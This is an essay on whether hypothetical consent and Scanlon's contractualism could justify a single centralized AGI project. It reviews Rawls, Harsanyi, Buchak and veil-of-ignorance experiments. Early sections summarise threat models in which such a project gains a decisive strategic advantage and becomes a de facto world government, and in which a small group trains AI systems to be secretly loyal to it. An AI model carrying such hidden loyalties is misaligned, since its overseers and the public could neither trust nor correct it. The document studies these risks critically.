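# Hypothetical and contractualist consent as a justification for centralized AI development

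## The proposal, the missing consent and the argument in outline

A centralized AGI project is a single controlled effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Its organisers would stop or absorb rival efforts. People who favour such a project mostly fear that several developers racing to be first may skimp on safety and cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. The project would hold power over billions of people, and almost none of them have agreed to it.

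Defenders of the project could reply by appealing to hypothetical consent, which is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions, for instance with good information and no private advantage to protect. They could also appeal to contractualism, a related view developed mainly by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is wrong if principles nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, so what matters is whether anyone has good enough grounds to refuse the project.

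### What the project would be

A company, a government or a coalition of states could control centralized AI development. A company would gain control by buying its competitors or by getting so far ahead that they gave up. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that it would keep control. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he expects the company's home government to intervene, which would lead to a hasty government project.

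Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a version of the proposal in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. The government would not have to own the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel firms to accept national defence contracts and can control the supply of the materials and services those contracts need. The government could claim the necessary computing power for its own project, making the largest training runs impossible for anyone else, though it is disputed how much the Act allows without approval from Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the United States to race, so a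 centralized project would not necessarily be cautious.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes the coalition form most fully, defining it as a project that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Member states would ban frontier training runs, the very large computations that produce the most capable models, anywhere outside the project. Forethought rates such a coalition as more legitimate than a project of the US government alone but less legitimate than a UN project, which it considers less feasible. The coalition's advantage over well-regulated private companies is that it is more likely to end in a monopoly.

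A monopoly appeals to people worried about safety because it would give developers more time. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), say this time would matter most between the arrival of human-level AI and that of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Developers would want to test for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, which at worst could kill everyone. Pausing to test is much easier for a developer with no rival close behind. According to Forethought, even a few months' pause could be very valuable, partly because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research themselves.

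Hadshar and Davidson accept this mechanism but doubt that it makes a large difference. Regulators could restrain a race between several companies. Competitors also scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety work to look responsible. Teams inside a single project might race one another too. Merging the Western developers would still leave China as a competitor. The merged project could pool its computing power and extend the American lead, which would let it go slower later, but China might respond by centralizing too or by trying harder to steal the trained model.

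Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its malpractice, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to outsiders. It would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies would. Designers could write checks and balances into its charter, but a project with enough power could abandon them. At the extreme, a small group could take permanent control of the country, perhaps by training the AI systems to be secretly loyal to that group. Hadshar and Davidson have little confidence in their conclusion, but they think it would be a mistake to be strongly confident in the opposite one.

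### How an AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill's note, published in January 2026, considers the most extreme form of the worry about power. It starts by assuming that alignment succeeds, so that developers can make an AGI pursue the goals they choose. Somebody must then choose those goals. The project may write a constitution for its AGI, but somebody must also settle the cases where the text is unclear and decide when to amend it, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, then, the project would have ultimate control over its AGI and the later systems it builds.

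The next premise is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems carry out AI research and so speed up their own improvement. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. MacAskill suggests that the project might then, for example, automate 99% or more of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Unless other actors check the project in time, it eventually determines what happens next for the world. It could give power back, say by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would still be its own decision, which is why MacAskill calls it a de facto world government.

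How far events would follow this path depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, whether the project can sustain it without outside suppliers, and who runs the project. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor or seize it. A national project has no such overseer, but foreign states could threaten war, or withhold equipment for making chips, until they received a copy of the model. Such threats would work less well against a coalition, which would have more hard power, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside. Adding members to make a project legitimate therefore has a drawback, since each new member is one fewer outsider able to restrain it. MacAskill still favours a coalition of democracies on interim terms, because its members could restrain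 one another.

MacAskill calls the examples speculative and the intelligence explosion "fairly likely". The companion note on an international project reports that its author now gives more weight to a muted explosion and to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, and is therefore more hesitant about the project. Others have become more alarmed. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported in September that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and in urging governments to act.

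Even if the intelligence explosion were muted, a centralized project would still face the question of legitimacy, which is whether it has the right to exercise power over particular people, not whether that power is beneficial. The project exercises power from its first day, when it tells other developers to stop. The stakes are higher on MacAskill's argument, because the project might come to rule everyone else as well.

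### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

No centralized project exists. In the United States, competing companies build the most capable systems, under an accord that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the one-page text as formalizing industry self-regulation, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each has promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and the accord places no limits on Chinese developers because all six companies are American.

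Stronger proposals have been made, and most of them would keep the developers separate. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require a permit from a new federal department for work on advanced AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the worst offenders would face 20 years in prison. Congress has passed none of the four bills.

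Public ownership goes further. Ackerman demands it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes both central management and public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and says such demands recur with every major technology. OpenAI has said it opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. A centralized project would therefore have to override some developers who object to it, as well as a public that nobody has asked.

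### Kinds of consent and what they could show

Actual consent is agreement that a real person has given, either explicitly or tacitly. People consent explicitly by signing, swearing or voting, and tacitly through their conduct. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey it while there. Hypothetical consent requires no act. Immanuel Kant, in an essay of 1793, treated the social contract as an idea of reason, by which a lawmaker should pass only laws that a whole people could have agreed to. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides from them who they will be. Kant's "could" is easier to satisfy than Rawls's "would", because a people could agree to many laws that it would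 not choose.

Philosophers have used consent to support several different conclusions, and an argument can establish one without establishing another. Consent may show that an arrangement is beneficial, since a deal that well-informed people would take is probably good for them. It may also show that an arrangement is legitimate. A neighbouring country might run a town's schools and water supply better than the town council does and still have no right to take them over. Finally, consent may show that people have a duty to obey. An arrangement can be legitimate without creating this duty, at least if legitimacy means only a permission to use force, just as a boxer has a right to land a punch but the opponent has no duty to stand still.

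A centralized project needs more than the first of these. Its organisers would stop other people's work, by force of law if necessary, so they would need a right to do it. They would also want a rival laboratory that could keep training in secret to have a moral reason to stop, beyond the fear of discovery. Hypothetical consent is most convincing as evidence of benefit. Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all concerns whether such consent can support the other two claims.

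Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, apply all three kinds of consent to the AI systems that already help decide welfare claims, policing, credit and immigration. They take their standards from Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and find that current practice falls short of all five. Explicit consent would require something like a formal opt-in, which citizens rarely get. Tacit consent fails by Locke's own standard, because conduct can signal agreement only where a person could realistically leave, and someone who cannot file taxes, prove their identity or claim benefits without an automated system does not have that option.

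The test of hypothetical consent does not depend on people being able to opt out, but Chung and Schiff doubt that anyone can apply it well to opaque systems. They imagine a healthcare model that is trained on biased data and allocates resources accordingly. People behind the veil of ignorance could not rationally endorse the results if they understood the bias, yet most of those affected lack the access and expertise to discover it. Chung and Schiff also cite Robert Nozick, who rejects the method outright. He argues that even if people would agree to an arrangement under imagined conditions, nobody has permission to impose it in reality. Where opting out is impractical, Chung and Schiff propose procedures that approximate the conditions for real consent. For example, a tax authority could give citizens a period to review and challenge new algorithmic rules before it applies them.

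Their summary table lists Rawls's original position under both explicit and hypothetical consent, although the parties in it are imaginary and no real person agrees to anything. The present argument requires a sharper distinction on this point.

Chung and Schiff write about administrative systems, and the difficulties they describe are greater for an AGI project. Nobody can get explicit consent from eight billion people. A treaty would record only the consent of governments, some of which do not represent their citizens. Tacit consent is unavailable because a person can leave a country but cannot escape a project that affects the whole world. If the project's defenders want to appeal to consent before it starts, only hypothetical consent remains.

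### The argument in three premises

Set out in full, the defence runs as follows:

1. Under fair conditions people would accept a centralized project, or at least could not reasonably reject a principle that permits one.
2. If people would accept an arrangement under fair conditions, its organisers may impose it on people who have never agreed to it.
3. The project that somebody actually builds is the one people would accept.

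If all three premises are true, the organisers may go ahead without asking. The premises call for different kinds of evidence. The first combines a theory of fair choice with estimates of how likely a race is to end in disaster and how likely a monopoly is to end in tyranny. Five sections test it, covering the rules for choosing behind the veil of ignorance, how those rules apply to a single AGI project, Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, how that test treats risk, and who the imagined parties are.

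The second premise is purely moral, so no discovery about AI could settle it. The section on the objection that hypothetical consent binds no one addresses it directly, and the section on presumed consent covers whether it might still hold in emergencies or other special circumstances. The third premise is a prediction about politics, covered in the section that compares the project people would accept with the one that would be built.

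A defender who strengthens one premise weakens others. Almost anyone would accept a project with perfect safeguards, generous sharing of benefits and a guaranteed end to its powers, so describing the project that way makes the first premise easy to defend but the third hard to believe. Similarly, if the defender imagines the people who choose as perfectly informed and impartial, their agreement is easier to predict, but they resemble actual people less, so actual people have more reason to ask why that choice should count as their own.

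## The veil of ignorance and the rules for choosing behind it

The first premise, that people would accept a centralized project under fair conditions, depends on what makes conditions fair and on how people would choose under them. The best-known account is Rawls's original position. The economist John Harsanyi had described a similar choice in 1953 and used it to derive a form of utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce as much well-being as possible. Rawls arrived at principles that give priority to the worst-off. They disagreed about how much the veil should hide and how a rational person chooses behind it.

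### What the parties know

Rawls imagines a group of people, called the parties, who must agree unanimously and permanently on principles of justice. These principles will govern the "basic structure" of their society, which includes its constitution, its economic system and the family. The parties choose from a list of established theories, including several kinds of utilitarianism. They do not judge individual policies, so using the veil to decide on a single AGI project already departs somewhat from what Rawls intended.

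The parties do not know their own class, sex, race, talents or religion, what they consider a good life, or whether they enjoy taking risks. Rawls also hides from them which generation they belong to and the particular facts about their society, such as its wealth and form of government.

The parties do know the general facts of economics, psychology, politics and biology. They know that resources are moderately scarce and that people care more about their own projects than about strangers' projects. They also know that almost any plan of life requires what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. A party who does not know whether she will be a nun or a merchant can still infer that she will want freedom of conscience, and that having money will not harm her because she can give it away.

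Rawls hides so much from the parties to stop them from choosing principles that favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts them with the parties to Locke's social contract, who know who they are. There, people with property can hold out for terms that suit them, and everyone else may give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society. Parties in the original position can't hold out in this way because they don't know which terms would suit them.

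The veil also makes unanimity possible. The parties have the same information and the same aims, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Rawls therefore treats the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. He says anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning within its limits on information. Because nobody bargains, the result depends largely on what this person knows and the rule she uses to choose.

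Rawls argues that a person behind the veil would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last condition is known as the difference principle.

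### Thick and thin veils

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, begins by distinguishing personal preferences from moral ones. A man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist expresses a personal preference. He makes a moral judgment if he compares the two systems as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in them, from the best-off person to the worst-off, so that in a society of *n* people each chance is 1/*n*. He may know everything about the society and what each member wants, but he must ignore which member he is.

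This veil is thin, while Rawls's is thick. Suppose 5% of the people in a society are slaves. Behind the thin veil, a person knows this proportion, so she can weigh her 5% chance of being a slave against what the other 95% gain. Behind the thick veil, she does not know what proportion of people are slaves, so she cannot calculate her chances.

One reason to prefer the thick veil is that people's desires may result from injustice. A person behind the thin veil counts people's existing desires, whatever their origin. If a segregated society has taught most of its members to despise a minority, the satisfaction they get from excluding that minority raises average satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses racial prejudice to show why Rawls wants the parties to judge institutions without knowing which desires those institutions have encouraged.

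Rawls also denies that the parties should treat possibilities as equally likely just because they have no evidence about which is more likely. Laplace had reasoned that if two urns contain different mixtures of red and black balls, and we have no idea which urn is in front of us, we should treat the two as equally likely. Rawls agrees that equal probabilities are the natural ones to use if we must use any, but he thinks the parties would distrust them because they rest on no evidence, the choice is fundamentally important, and the parties will want their descendants to regard the choice as responsible.

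Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. He gives the example of a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and $100 if the candidate does not. Refusing both bets would be irrational, since they cost nothing, and anyone who takes the first acts as though the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning. Similarly, a person who considers only the worst outcome acts as though that outcome were nearly certain.

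Harsanyi also defends equal chances as an expression of the moral idea that everyone's interests count the same. This defence makes no claim about what is likely, so Rawls's point about missing evidence does not affect it. A critic can still ask why equal concern for people should mean an equal chance of living each person's life, since there are other ways of treating people as equals.

### Three rules and one example

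The table shows yearly incomes, in thousands of dollars, in three hypothetical societies, each divided into three equal groups. For simplicity, each $1,000 counts as one unit of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. The last three columns show each society's score under three rules of choice, with each rule's winner in bold.

| Society | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Expected utility | Maximin | Risk-weighted expected utility |
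|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48 | 120 | **60** | 12 | 36 |
| B | 27 | 45 | 81 | 51 | 27 | **39** |
| C | 30 | 36 | 48 | 38 | **30** | 34 |

**Expected utility.** A person who follows this rule multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If all the chances are equal, every p is 1/*n* and the formula reduces to the average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/*n*. For society A this is (12 + 48 + 120)/3 = 60. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism is that a person behind the thin veil who maximizes expected utility will therefore choose the society with the highest average utility.

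Counting dollars as utility makes the rule's choices look riskier than they are, since most people value an extra $1,000 less the richer they are. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, society B has the highest average and society A comes second. Harsanyi infers people's utilities from the risks they would take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Rawls objected that such measurements reflect people's taste for gambling, which has no moral importance. According to Harsanyi, they reflect how much people care about what they could win or lose.

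The rule also requires comparing different people's welfare. Harsanyi wants the chooser to imagine having another person's tastes as well as that person's income, just as anyone planning meals for a student dormitory should ask whether the students like fish. Rawls doubts that we can make such comparisons reliably enough for a theory of justice, which is one reason his parties think in terms of primary goods.

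**Maximin.** A person who follows maximin looks at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. If u₁ is the position of the worst-off, the value of a society is simply

M = u₁

Society C wins because its poorest members have 30. Changing how much the other two thirds have would not affect the result, as long as they still have more than the poorest.

In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls describes maximin as an unusual rule that does not suit most decisions. He illustrates it with three investments. One gains at least $500 whatever happens. The others could gain as much as $1,200 or $1,400, but they could also lose $700 or $800. Maximin favours the safe investment, and Rawls thinks this kind of caution is reasonable under three conditions:

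- The person has no reliable way of estimating probabilities.
- She cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The alternatives include outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a very high degree. The thick veil removes the probabilities. His two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, while utilitarianism might permit serious losses of liberty, or even slavery, if they raised average utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work gave the absence of probabilities only a minor role and relied on the other two conditions. If he was right, the case for caution does not depend entirely on a thick veil.

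However, these conditions do not justify maximin for every choice in the table. Suppose nobody can live decently on $12,000 but $27,000 is enough. A person then has good reason to avoid society A, but much less reason to prefer C to B, because the worst outcome in B is acceptable too. Choosing C would give the poorest an extra $3,000, at a cost of $9,000 to each person in the middle and $33,000 to each of the richest. To defend C, Rawls must either claim that people care little for anything above the minimum or give a separate argument for the difference principle.

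**Risk-weighted expected utility.** The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a rule that allows for caution without ignoring everything except the worst outcome. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats each option as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of further benefits, each less likely than the one before. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, the formula is

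REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function, r, turns the probability of getting a benefit into the weight a person gives it. A certain benefit has weight 1, an impossible benefit has weight 0, and the weight never falls as the probability rises. The table uses r(p) = p², which describes a cautious person. In society A everyone gets at least 12. Two thirds of people get 36 more, which has weight 4/9 and adds 16. One third get a further 72, which has weight 1/9 and adds 8. The total is 36. The same calculation for society B gives 27 + 8 + 4 = 39. This function gives the poorest third five times as much weight as the richest third.

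If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is zero for everything short of certainty, it gives maximin. Both older rules are therefore special cases of Buchak's, and they differ in how much caution they require. In her example, a person chooses between a secure but dull job with a utility of 4 and a risky job at a start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. Someone who maximizes expected utility should take the start-up job. With r(p) = p², that job is worth only about 3.1, so the person should stay in the secure one.

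### Harsanyi's criticism of maximin and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi argues that people who followed maximin in ordinary life could never cross a street. In another of his examples, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent job in Chicago that would require her to fly there the next day. The worst that can happen if she stays is that she has a bad job, while if she goes she could die in a plane crash. Under maximin she must therefore stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the better job.

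This example refutes maximin as a rule for all decisions, but Rawls never said it was one. It fails two of his conditions for using maximin, since there are statistics on plane crashes and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Rawls himself had offered a more abstract counterexample. One gamble pays either 0 or *n* dollars, and another pays either 1/*n* dollars or 1 dollar. Maximin always favours the second, which is absurd when *n* is large. Rawls answered that such choices do not arise in real societies, because equal liberties and open competition for positions tend to keep the gap between the prospects of rich and poor from growing so wide.

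Harsanyi's other examples concern the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient because he is worse off, although the other patient would benefit far more. In a larger society, it would also justify a very expensive treatment that slightly helped the worst-off person, even if many talented students had to forgo higher education to pay for it.

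Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, a short paper for economists. He says that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. He also says that maximin is a principle for large-scale institutions and does not apply to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" because a health service has to make the doctor's choice for hundreds of thousands of patients. He asked at what number of people the principles of morality would change.

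Harsanyi is right that numbers alone cannot matter under the difference principle. But the principle compares the long-term prospects of social groups. The most seriously ill patients are not a social group in Rawls's sense, so it is less obvious than Harsanyi suggests that the principle would favour them in every health budget. His education examples are harder for Rawls to answer, because schooling directly affects people's long-term prospects.

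One of Rawls's independent arguments, as Buchak reports it, is that utilitarianism makes an extreme psychological demand because it may require the worst-off to have less so that people who already have more can have still more. The difference principle requires sacrifices from the better-off, but they remain better-off. Buchak thinks how hard a sacrifice is to accept is a matter of degree. People at the top might fairly easily give up 20 units of utility so that people at the bottom could gain 10, but they might not accept a loss of 2,000 units for the same gain.

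The other defence of the parties' caution is that they can never revise their choice and know it will affect everything else they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this caution to buying insurance, which people do without being unusually timid. Even someone who loves gambling would have reason, behind the veil, to protect his liberties, since he might otherwise end up in a repressive society that does not let him gamble.

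Harsanyi maintains that whenever maximin leads to a sensible decision, expected utility leads to the same decision or one nearly as good. Suppose, for example, that a guaranteed life has a utility of 100, a slightly better life has 105, and an intolerable life has −1,000. These utilities already reflect two of Rawls's conditions, because there is little to gain above the guaranteed minimum and a great deal to lose below it. Maximin rules out gambling on the better life, and expected utility favors the gamble only if the chance of the intolerable life is below about 0.45%. If nobody knows that chance, a person who maximizes expected utility must rely on her best guess, while Rawls would have her take the guaranteed life.

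### How much caution is reasonable

Buchak holds that people can rationally differ in their attitudes to risk, which raises a problem behind the veil, where nobody knows their own attitude. Her solution draws on how we make decisions for strangers. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you do not know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly relieve a pulled muscle. If the injuries are equally likely, you should use ice, even if you would risk heat on your own shoulder. You may use heat if he tells you he would take the risk.

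Buchak concludes that when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for him as the most cautious reasonable person would. A woman who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but she is not reasonable, because she gives too much weight to the worst case. If everyone behind the veil has the most cautious reasonable attitude, they will give extra weight to people who are worse off than others in their society and some weight to everyone else. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism.

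She adopts, without defending, Harsanyi's assumptions that everyone has an equal chance of being anyone and that we can compare people's utilities. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the equal-chance assumption as untenable. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises a different objection, which applies when the social outcomes are themselves uncertain. Her theory derives its principles from individual preferences, yet when extended to such cases it can recommend an option even when every rational individual prefers another, or when another is certain to produce a better distribution.

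The parties could also choose by a rule other than these three. Many people are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer known odds to unknown ones even when the unknown odds might be better. Such a person could maximize expected utility when she knows the probabilities and become far more cautious when she does not. Parties like her will favour a form of egalitarianism that differs from all three positions.

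### What people choose when researchers simulate a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi describe what rational people should choose, and neither claims to predict what real people would choose. But if a defender of a centralized project says that people "would" accept it, evidence about real people is relevant.

Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1987, in *Choices of Principles of Distributive Justice in Experimental Groups*. They put undergraduates at American universities into small groups and asked each group to agree on a rule for distributing income. The rule could maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. The researchers assigned participants to income classes at random only after the discussion, and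 paid them accordingly.

The groups tended to agree to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Fewer than 5% of the participants preferred to maximize the lowest income, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle. In the three-society example, the groups' rule with a minimum of $25,000 would select B, because A falls below the minimum and C has a lower average income than B.

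The students' refusal to leave the minimum to chance supports one part of Rawls's argument, but their concern for gains above the minimum counts against another. Rawls needs people to care little about such gains if they are to prefer the difference principle to an average with a guaranteed minimum. The sums were modest, so people might care less about further gains if the minimum secured a decent life.

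A later experiment, *Decisions behind the veil*, added fair equality of opportunity to the principles participants could choose from. Participants widely supported both this principle and utilitarianism, but put utilitarianism first when the two conflicted. Rawls, by contrast, ranks fair opportunity above any increase in total or average welfare.

Psychologists have applied the veil to more specific dilemmas. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma. In one dilemma, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing another person to his death. The others concerned a shortage in a hospital, a real donation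 to a more or less effective charity, and policy on self-driving cars. In all four, thinking about the veil first made people more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall. Huang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including better reasoning about probabilities and general perspective-taking.

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take the findings as further support for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. But the trolley case cannot show that people reject maximin, because someone dies whether or not the bystander pushes. The worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin gives no answer. Rawls's tie-breaking rule, which compares the second-worst positions, favours saving the five. So does Buchak's rule for anyone who gives any extra weight to a better chance of survival.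 The experiment tests whether people behind a veil will override an objection to killing, and all three rules favour the same choice once the parties consider only their own prospects.

The clearest evidence that a veil reduces self-interest comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy for scarce ventilators they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older. The question increased support for saving younger patients among 414 participants, and again in a replication with 1,276. Older participants had opposed giving priority to the young, and reasoning behind the veil reversed their view. The replication shows that the effect is reliable with this method and these kinds of participants, but it is less informative than an independent test because the same team ran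 both studies.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues asked 2,508 participants across five studies to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. In one task, the members gathered wood from land of unequal quality, and the assistant could either maximize the group's total harvest or concentrate on helping the worst-off member. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position, when changing it might have benefited them.

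Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained these choices. Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often, unprompted. They seem to have brought their own concern for fairness, which complicates the comparison with Rawls. In his account, the parties consider only their own interests and the veil makes the result fair. Similarly, Buchak cites a health care study by Nord in which people gave the interests of the worst-off patients roughly five times as much weight as those of the best-off, although most of them were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

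The results of the income-rule and AI-assistant experiments are consistent. People choosing an assistant could only have it help the worst-off or maximize the total, with no compromise available, so those who wanted a guaranteed minimum might have chosen to help the worst-off. Someone who followed Buchak's rule with enough caution would make the same choice. Only a longer list of options, like the one Frohlich and his colleagues used, can show whether people want a guaranteed minimum or want to raise the minimum as far as possible.

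### From the laboratory to a choice for everyone

All of these experiments involve small payments or imagined deaths. People who would risk a few dollars for a higher average might refuse to risk their liberty, which is the kind of loss that Rawls's argument for caution concerns. Larger payments would help only a little, because researchers could not ethically expose participants to a real chance of death or permanent subjection. The experiments also end within hours, whereas the parties in the original position must live with their choice permanently.

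The experiments also differ from the AGI case in what participants know about probabilities. Researchers usually tell participants how many people will gain and lose, or let them work it out from the dilemma, which puts them behind Harsanyi's thin veil. With AGI, the people choosing would also be uncertain about how likely each outcome was. If someone accepts a known one-in-six chance of death to avoid a five-in-six chance, that does not show how she would choose between two projects whose dangers even experts cannot estimate with confidence.

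The experiments are more useful as evidence about how people reason. A defender of centralization could use a simulated veil to test whether people would still support the project if they did not know whether they would belong to the country that controls it. Majority support would not settle the moral question, because Rawls describes unanimous agreement. Frohlich and his colleagues did obtain agreement within groups, but the members could talk to one another, chose from the same few rules, and were all students at American universities.

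## Whether people behind the veil would choose a single AGI project

Several writers have applied a veil of ignorance to AI, though not to the choice between one developer and many. Their work helps identify what people behind the veil would care about. Whether those people would choose a single project depends on how likely they think each outcome is, how bad they think tyranny would be, and what other options they have.

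### What the parties would want from AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) asks how to choose principles for AI when people hold reasonable but conflicting moral beliefs. Developers who built a powerful system around one moral theory would impose that theory on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel considers fairer methods, including asking what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

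Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, expects the parties to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, just as we have different rules for individuals and states, but he thinks some principles would apply widely. The parties would probably want a low risk of accidents and misuse, and they would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want humans to keep some control, because each knows she will have her own life to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and the people who lose. The strongest version of this last principle requires AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

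Gabriel's principles concern how AI systems behave and whom they benefit, and they conflict on who should build AGI. Preventing accidents favors a single project if ending the race makes misalignment less likely, but preventing misuse and preserving human control count against one if it would leave a few people in charge of everyone else. Gabriel does not say how much weight the parties would give each principle, so his list cannot settle whether they would choose a single project.

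### How far the real veil has lifted

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that real uncertainty about the future already acts as a partial veil. When they wrote, nobody was sure when or where advanced AI would arrive, or who would build it. Most people value extra wealth less the richer they are, so almost everyone would benefit from a scheme that, like insurance, redistributes some of the gains. Anyone who might lose out therefore has a selfish reason to support it.

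Bostrom and colleagues make a similar argument about power. Most people would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so this preference suggests that people care much less about further power once they control their own lives. They conclude that power should remain widely distributed, at least enough for individuals to run their own lives.

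Their argument also suggests that the parties can evaluate tyranny as though they were certain to be subjects. If 1,000 people ruled a world of 8 billion, someone behind the veil would have a 1 in 8 million chance of being a ruler. For that chance to add even one unit to the expected utility of tyranny, a ruler's life would have to be worth 8 million units more than a subject's.

The real veil of ignorance about who will lead in AI has partly lifted since then. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a coalition in which the United States would have 52% of the votes, partly because it already dominates AI. People in Nigeria or Brazil can be fairly sure that their own governments will not lead. A sharing scheme is a form of insurance, and insurance works best when people buy it before they know who will need it. The US government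 therefore has less selfish reason to join such a scheme now than it would if any country might win.

Individual Americans still do not know whether China will catch up, which company or agency will build AGI, or whether ordinary citizens will have any influence over it. Their nationality will not protect them if alignment fails. An American nurse therefore has a much stronger selfish reason to want limits on the project's power than a president or the head of a leading company does.

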